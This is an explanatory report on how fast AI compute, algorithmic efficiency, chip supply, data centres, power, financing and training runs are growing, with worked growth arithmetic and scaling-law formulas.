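# How fast AI hardware, software and capability are growing

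## What is growing and how growth is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. Today's leading systems are general-purpose models, single programs that can do all of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, attributes their progress to three inputs, which are computing power (often called "compute"), better algorithms and data. All three have grown exponentially in recent years, so researchers often express their growth as a yearly multiple, such as "5 times a year".

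### Training a model and running it

A model of this kind is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. These strengths are the model's parameters, and the number of parameters is the model's size. The parameters start out random. During training, a program gives the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with one example after another, billions or trillions of times.

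A language model's training examples are text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the first stage, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

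Pretraining has a built-in score, the loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, that token carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a probability of one half gives one bit and one eighth gives three. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains this quantity as the number of bits it takes to store the token for someone who has the same model. The loss is the average over a whole text, and lower is better. For these two tokens the average is two bits, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. The perplexity is therefore four, and the loss, as its logarithm, is also called log-perplexity.

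Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and that text is absent from the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a series of losses that OpenAI measured for 13 of its models on one fixed sample of its own code, which it intended to keep out of the training data.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on feedback from people or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. Sources disagree about how much post-training adds. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it mostly harnesses intelligence that pretraining has already produced. The *International AI Safety Report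 2026* concludes that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used.

That last item is inference, which means running a finished model. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, but it still uses computing power. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, use much more per question.

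The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) by 2025.

### Two senses of self-improvement

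Training any neural network, even a photo classifier, is self-improvement of a sort, because the parameters change and the loss falls without an engineer deciding what the network should learn from each example. This improvement stops when the training run ends.

The phrase "self-improving AI" usually refers to AI systems that do part of the work of building their successors. A weak form of this is already ordinary practice, since by the end of 2025 developers were routinely using AI to write training code and generate training data. The idea of a strong form predates the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965), a statistician, imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Good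 called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument doesn't specify how much better each generation would be than the last or how long it would take to arrive, and if the gains shrink fast enough, there is no explosion.

Twenty years later Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the rates in. One of the essay's milestones was a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement, which nobody had managed: Eurisko, a program by the researcher Douglas Lenat, had succeeded in several problem areas but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. The equations concern a later point, when machines can stand in for human scientists. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on artificial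 researchers. Money buys machines, so *c* grows at the rate *R* times *x*. Researchers make computing cheaper, so the percentage growth of *x* is proportional to *c*. Solomonoff chose the constant, *A*, so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years, which makes it (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Together the two equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2

In ordinary exponential growth the rate is proportional to the size, but here it depends on the square of the size, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. If *R* is 0.1, meaning that a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, that date is about 11 years away. Cutting the spending tenfold only delays it until a little over 21 years from the start.

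Solomonoff noted that a result of infinity usually means the equations break down nearby, so he claimed only that growth would be at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. Even that required computing to keep getting cheaper through technologies that nobody had yet invented. The feedback loop in this version depends on hardware that somebody has to keep paying for. Much of the present debate is about a software feedback loop, in which better AI finds better methods, which produce better AI on the same chips.

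### The arithmetic of growth

Most of the inputs to AI grow by a roughly constant factor each year, and there are three common ways of quoting such growth. The yearly factor, *g*, is the size at the end of a year divided by the size at the start. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. The third is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that it gains in a year. To convert:

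- doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*
- orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*
- yearly factor = 2 to the power of (12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.699), or a doubling every 5.2 months (log₁₀ 2 / log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.43 years). Five years at this pace would multiply compute by 5⁵ = 3,125, which explains the roughly 3,000-fold increase in compute per model that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for 2030 if the trend lasts.

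| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 7.6 times |
| 2 | 12 months | 0.30 | 32 times |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 243 times |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125 times |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 100,000 times |
| 15 | 3.1 months | 1.18 | about 760,000 times |

The three forms can make the same change look larger or smaller. If a doubling time drops from 7 months to 3.5, the orders of magnitude per year double, but the yearly factor is squared, rising from about 3.3 to nearly 11. It is then correct to say both that growth is twice as fast and that the yearly factor has more than tripled.

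Yearly growth factors are suspect when they are calculated from short intervals. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for twelve months, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, which nobody believes. The gap came from differences in the two companies' methods and data, so it doesn't measure a month of progress.

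### Effective compute

When two quantities are multiplied, their growth factors multiply too. Effective compute, for example, is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to a reference year. A common central estimate for pretraining, with very wide error bars, is that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, this year's methods reach last year's performance with a third of the compute. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 15. The orders of magnitude add (0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18), and effective compute doubles about every three months.

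*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave an early definition, based on how much more compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to reach the level of 2018 with more data, more parameters and some tuning, but no new ideas. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Efficiency grew 25-fold, measured by the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 7.5 million times more compute. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, and it is, because it applies an efficiency gain from image recognition to training runs that included game-playing and language systems.

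*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that effective compute for language models has grown 22-billion-fold since 2014. It attributes slightly under two-thirds of that growth to physical computing, which grew about a million-fold. That share makes sense only if growth is measured in orders of magnitude, with physical computing contributing 6 of the 10.3.

There is good reason to doubt that the two factors grow independently, as multiplying them assumes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs: the transformer, which underlies most current language models, and the LSTM, which it displaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to figures Epoch AI quotes from their curves, it needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A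 laboratory that adopted the transformer and then only bought more chips would therefore show rising efficiency every year when measured against the LSTM, but no change when measured against an early transformer.

Some of the 3-times-a-year growth in efficiency may therefore be a consequence of the 5-times-a-year growth in compute. Multiplying the two rates still describes past growth, provided that the efficiency figure comes from the scale actually in use. It is much less reliable as a forecast if compute stops growing, because it assumes that efficiency would keep improving anyway. How much less reliable is hard to say, because the experiments stayed below about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions about large models extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude.

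Finding better methods also depends on compute, because it takes experiments, and some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. A laboratory short of chips would therefore probably discover less. The gains from separate improvements do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one at a time, the gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the individual gains had predicted 21.7-fold.

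Distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a large one, creates a different problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent model's performance with 3% of the training compute. This looks like an enormous efficiency gain because the usual accounting leaves out the parent's compute, but it does not improve on the best available model. The "fixed level of performance" in the definition must also be measured on a particular test, and *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the result could depend on which test is used.

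### Why growth in inputs is not growth in capability

Effective compute is still a measure of the inputs to training, not of capability. Pretraining loss falls quite regularly as training compute rises, in patterns known as scaling laws. But loss is an average over tokens, most of them routine, and a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in what a model can do.

Test scores have a similar defect. Hernandez and Brown note that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. Composite scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many tests into one number, avoid the ceiling of any single test, but the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the scale. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in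 September 2024. Training compute grows by a multiple each year while the index rises by a number of points, so we can't tell whether the returns to compute are good or poor without knowing how much capability 14 points represents.

Capability can also improve while the measured inputs stay the same. Language models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, with no new training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) compared reasoning models whose parameters are public and whose base models had the same perplexity. Their ECI scores still rose over time, at 52% of the speed of the best public models (95% interval 35% to 75%). This is some evidence against the view that post-training mostly harnesses abilities already acquired in pretraining, although Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading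 closed models.

Finally, a model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the relationship between benchmark results and real-world performance among the things researchers understand poorly.

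## Chips and data centres

Almost all of AI's computing power comes from AI chips, processors that carry out a great many multiplications and additions at once. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and two-thirds of the computing power. Google came second with its TPUs, ahead of Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of these companies only design their chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them. Huawei has a separate supply chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

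The supply of computing power grows when each dollar buys more performance and when buyers spend more dollars. Both have been happening.

### What makes a chip faster

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the arithmetic) on a chip doubles about every two years, which comes to a factor of 23 over nine years. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 (2025) has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 (2016), so transistor counts explain only part of the gain. Designers also devoted more of the chip to the multiplications that neural networks need, put more silicon into each package and let it draw more power. In Epoch AI's sales data, the A100 (2020) is rated at 400 watts, the H100 (2022) at 700 and the B200 (2024) at 1,200.

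Lower precision is another source of speed. A computer can store a number in 32 bits or, more coarsely, in 16, 8 or 4. Neural networks tolerate coarse numbers well, and as a rough rule halving the bits doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, a factor of eight, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. (The factor of 200 leaves this gain out, because it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.)

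A chip also has to move a model's parameters from memory to the circuits that multiply them, and it does this again for every token the model writes. If memory is too slow, those circuits sit idle. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Gentic.news, drawing on Nvidia's documents, gives a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 8 for the B200.

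Large models do not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up a terabyte, so storing it requires 13 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. The chips must continually exchange intermediate results, and if the links between them are slow, they can spend much of their time waiting. One of Nvidia's racks joins 72 chips from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, into a single group with 13.5 terabytes of memory.

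### The H100-equivalent

Because AI chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts the number of each kind into H100-equivalents. It divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

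The unit measures only arithmetic speed. An H200 counts the same as an H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it 43% faster. The figures also come from specification sheets, while the speed of a real workload depends on its software, memory and the links between chips.

Computing power alone leaves out memory and links, which makes a large difference when measuring the capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by an index that takes both into account, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

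### Performance per dollar

For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold and divided it by what their buyers paid:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units) ÷ Σ (price × units)

The sums cover 24 types of chip, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. Computing performance per dollar rose from 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second to about 1.4 trillion. An exponential curve fitted to the 12 quarters grows by a factor of 1.49 a year (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66), doubling every 1.7 years.

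Growth was rarely close to that average in any quarter. Until mid-2024, most of the money went on the H100, and performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. Spending then shifted to Blackwell chips, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times the performance of a dollar spent on an H100.

The three years contain only one such changeover, so the yearly rate depends heavily on how one fits the trend line. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Across chip generations since the early 2010s, Epoch AI finds a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32% a year. Growth may really have accelerated, or the recent rate may be higher only because the three-year period ends soon after a new generation arrived.

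Prices also include the seller's profit, and Nvidia's margins are high. Google and Amazon build chips mainly for their own data centres and pay only their manufacturing partners, which is partly why the measured performance per dollar of Google's TPU v6e is 5.9 times the H100's. An outside buyer would probably have paid more for the TPU. If Nvidia cut its prices, measured performance per dollar would rise without any change in the chips.

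### Sales and the total stock

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI combines company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. A typical 90% interval for its estimates spans a factor of two.

Sales grew far faster in 2023, by about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, based on adding up the individual chips in Epoch AI's earlier data. Shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

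Until October 2026 the usual figure for growth was 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). Epoch AI had obtained it by fitting one exponential to all quarterly sales since 2022, which averaged one boom year of growth at 6 times with two slower years at 2.5. Sales never settled at the 3.3 rate, so projecting it forward would have overstated later growth. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence is not statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chips, called Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July.

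Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives 1.7, which is roughly the factor by which spending on chips has grown each year. The estimate is rough because the two rates cover slightly different periods, but it suggests that bigger budgets have contributed more than better chips.

Epoch AI's own summary and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) both present the figure of 3.3 as the growth of the total stock of computing power, although it came from quarterly sales. The stock is the accumulation of past sales, and it grows at the same rate as sales only if sales have grown steadily for a long time.

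Epoch AI estimates that new installations grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and that the stock tripled. If the stock at the start of 2025 is counted as 1, installations were 2 in 2025 and 2 ÷ 2.7 = 0.74 in 2024, which leaves a stock of 0.26 at the end of 2023. The stock therefore grew almost fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. Its growth is slowing after a delay, following the slowdown in installations. If installations grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 5 to the existing 3, and the stock will grow 2.7-fold.

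By the end of 2025 the chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were in operation. A stock that triples every year grows from 16 million to 20 million in about two and a half months, so the gap is equivalent to a delay of about that long between delivery and use. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this has little effect on the total because most of the chips were shipped in the last two years.

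AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 as part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projected that the stock of AI chips would reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It assumed that better chips would multiply the stock by 1.35 each year and that more chips would multiply it by 1.65. There were 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so the stock would have to grow 2.5 times a year to reach 100 million on schedule, which is close to the current rate of sales growth.

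### The largest data centres

The size of a single site matters because a model is easier to train when the chips are close together. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track how many chips the largest sites hold. It finds that the record has doubled every seven months, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, since August 2024, shortly before Colossus 1 became the largest site. It also finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year over the longer period from 2019.

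| Date | Site | Company | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (the former xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,500,000 |
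| October 2027 (planned) | Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2,000,000 |
| November 2027 (planned) | Cedar Rapids | QTS | 3,500,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion | Meta | 3,700,000 |

Anthropic, which appears twice in the table, develops the Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's New Carlisle site had a capacity of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, and had cost $35 billion. Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

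A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. If the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre doubled every seven months, it would grow twelvefold in that time, so a company that wanted to open the largest site would have to plan for twelve times the capacity of today's largest. Nobody seems to be doing this. Extending the trend to January 2028 gives more than 5 million H100-equivalents, while Hyperion, the largest known project, should have 3.7 million.

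This suggests a slowdown, but it is not conclusive, because Epoch AI's database covers 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers* page, and companies change their plans. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July; by November its estimate was 1.5 million.

### Electric power

A modern AI chip at full load uses about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the combined draw of all the chips it tracked at more than 10 gigawatts. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that. AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

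Epoch AI estimates that chips' computation per watt improves by roughly 40% a year, though the doubling time it also gives, 2.7 years, implies closer to 30%. But computation per dollar has risen about as fast, so a dollar's worth of new chips needs roughly as much electricity as before, and demand for power grows in step with spending on chips. If demand multiplied by 1.7 each year, it would rise tenfold in a little over four years, which is faster than grids usually expand.

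So far, data centre builders have found enough power. The record for electrical capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, but this record leaves out projects that never got a connection. The short delay between the sale of chips and their use is better evidence that power has been sufficient, because a severe shortage by the end of 2025 would have left more chips in warehouses. It is unclear whether builders will still find enough power when the stock of chips is several times larger.

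### Packaging, memory and logic

A finished AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring between them, a process called CoWoS, because ordinary packaging cannot make enough connections. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), CoWoS was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, and Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took nearly all of the output.

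TSMC responded by expanding its CoWoS capacity. According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase in two years. The shortage eased during 2025.

Memory then became the scarcer part. The four designers used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, and the three companies that make almost all of it (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) had effectively sold out. Each new chip needs more memory: Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component costs by the end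 of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

The memory makers are expanding too. Micron valued the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, although some of that increase may come from higher prices rather than more memory. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines for them. US export controls also closed off sales to China, which had been a major buyer, freeing supply for the American chip designers. Even so, Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, long after the packaging shortage ended.

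The supply of logic has been less of a problem. AI chips used only about 12% of the world's most advanced logic production in 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. AI chip designers could get more by outbidding those customers, without waiting for a new factory. This reserve is large but can be used only once. If AI's needs grew 1.65 times a year, as AI 2027 assumed for chip production, they would fill all of today's capacity in about four years. A shortage will probably come sooner, because Rubin and other new chips need TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is only part of that capacity.

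### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their combined capital spending, most of it now for AI, rose from $95 billion in the 2020 financial year to around $490 billion in the year to May 2026, according to FactSet (2026). Until recently they could pay for this out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before any investment.

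Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the five companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing by 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If these trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or a quarter later after adjusting for seasonal swings. On the trends for individual companies, Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow by June 2026 and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet and Meta would follow in 2027, and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

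Companies that cross the line can keep spending by using their reserves, borrowing or issuing shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and Amazon sold bonds. All five companies remain profitable, but accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life, so most of today's spending has not yet been deducted from profits.

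If both trends continued, outside money would have to cover 28% of capital spending a year after the crossing and nearly half after two years. Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading developers. FactSet points to a longer-term weakness: the cloud companies depend heavily on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their spending will eventually depend on how fast AI revenue catches up.

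Suppose investors lost patience and spending on chips could grow only as fast as operating cash flow, at 23% a year. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the computing power sold would still grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, doubling every 14 months instead of every 9.

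## Training compute and model size

AI developers use their chips to run finished models for customers, try out research ideas and train new models. The compute used to train a model has attracted the most attention, because raising it has consistently produced better models. Leading developers now rarely publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### How to estimate a training run

The usual formula is

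C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process a token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, because the program goes back through the network and calculates how the error depends on each layer's parameters and on its inputs. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, such as comparing the tokens in a text with one another.

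Some models use only part of the network to process each token, and N then counts only the parameters in use, called active parameters. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For GPT-3, which OpenAI described in full in 2020, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens give 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI lists it at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

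If N or D is secret, the hardware offers another route:

C = number of chips × peak speed of each × length of the run × utilisation

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, is often only 30% to 40% because they spend time waiting for memory and for each other. According to an unconfirmed leak in 2023, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leak also listed 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, for which 6ND gives the same total. The leaked figures are therefore consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong.

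### Five times a year

The growth rate of 5 times a year since 2020 is for language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Over the whole period, compute has grown about 10,000-fold. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI recommended using a rate of 4 to 5 times a year. Training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. These rates don't show that growth has sped up, because they are too close together and cover sets of models that are too different.

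Training compute has grown through the use of more chips, longer runs and faster chips. Epoch AI found that, among the ten largest models at any time since 2018, the number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips supplied about 40% of the growth, longer runs a third and faster chips the rest. Multiplying the three factors gives compute growth of 3.6 times a year, while the direct estimate for the same set of models is 4.2. Many models lack one of the three figures, and the two methods agree for the models that have all three.

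Costs provide a rough check on the growth of compute. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, and performance per dollar by 1.49, so compute should have grown by 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2 a year. Unlike the cost figure, the 1.49 covers only the years since 2023, and the longer-run rate of about 1.32 would give 4.6. Both results fall within the interval of 4 to 6. The check isn't fully independent, since most estimates of training cost start from the number of chips and the length of the run.

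### The largest runs

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 followed in July with about 5 × 10²⁶, the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so larger runs may be missing.

Even before then, in 2023, training compute was known for only 44 of 70 notable new models, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The paper projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Such counts matter legally because the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

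Developers sometimes correct wrong guesses about training compute. Anthropic contacted the business professor Ethan Mollick to explain that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's account.

Outside estimates of the training compute for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, are around 10²⁷ FLOP and rest on guesses about hardware. For example, 200,000 H100s running for three months, each at 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and 40% utilisation, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That many chips would have been about a sixth of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025, so the guess is reasonable. But the total would fall by half if the company trained in 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed, or for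 six weeks instead of three months. Such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Extending the trend from Grok 4 to December 2026 puts the largest training run at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On the same assumptions, that run would take 800,000 H100-equivalents for three months. Colossus 2 has nearly twice as many, but nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them has done a training run this large.

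### What more compute buys

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training data, since 6ND can't exceed the budget. Scaling laws help with this choice. The standard form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the pretraining loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on too little text. Researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then fit the constants A, B, *a* and *b*.

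For a given compute budget, the loss is lowest when *a*A/Nᵃ = *b*B/Dᵇ, that is, when a little more compute would reduce the loss equally whether spent on parameters (N) or tokens (D). The best N therefore grows as C to the power *b*/(*a* + *b*), and the best D as C to the power *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the best model size, N, grows with training compute, C, as C^0.73. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. The developers of GPT-3 and its rivals followed this advice. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow about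 equally, each by a factor of 3.2 for a tenfold increase in compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the two teams to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the adjustments shrinks during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Porian and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 result and traced it to other causes: Kaplan's team had left out the compute in the network's last layer, given small models too long a warm-up and failed to tune the training settings to each size. After correcting these, they got the 2022 result and found that the schedule was not essential.

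To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on almost every test. The constants show where Gopher's extra error came from. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found a mistake in the published fit and, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated it as

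L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

with loss in natural-log units, each worth 1.44 bits. For Gopher, the penalty for size is 0.05 and the penalty for data 0.13. For Chinchilla they are nearly equal, at 0.08 and 0.08, and the total is lower.

The same constants imply that, if a developer always divides the budget in the best way, the loss above the floor E is proportional to C to the power −0.18. Each fivefold increase in compute, about a year's growth, therefore removes a quarter of the remaining loss above E. This assumes that methods stay the same, and it extrapolates from models far smaller than today's.

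### Why models shrank and then grew again

GPT models grew from 117 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion in 2023. The leading models then became smaller. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated from the models' prices and speeds that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, give or take a factor of two.

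The reason was the compute needed to run them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and a popular model generates trillions of tokens. A scaling law that minimises only training compute ignores this. By the formula above, a model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss with 2.6 times as many training tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but generating each token would take half as much. Its total compute would be lower than Chinchilla's after about 2.5 trillion generated tokens, which is not many for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

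Memory was also a constraint, because a trillion parameters at 8 bits each would not fit on one server of eight H100s. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers were also spending heavily on experiments before committing to a long run.

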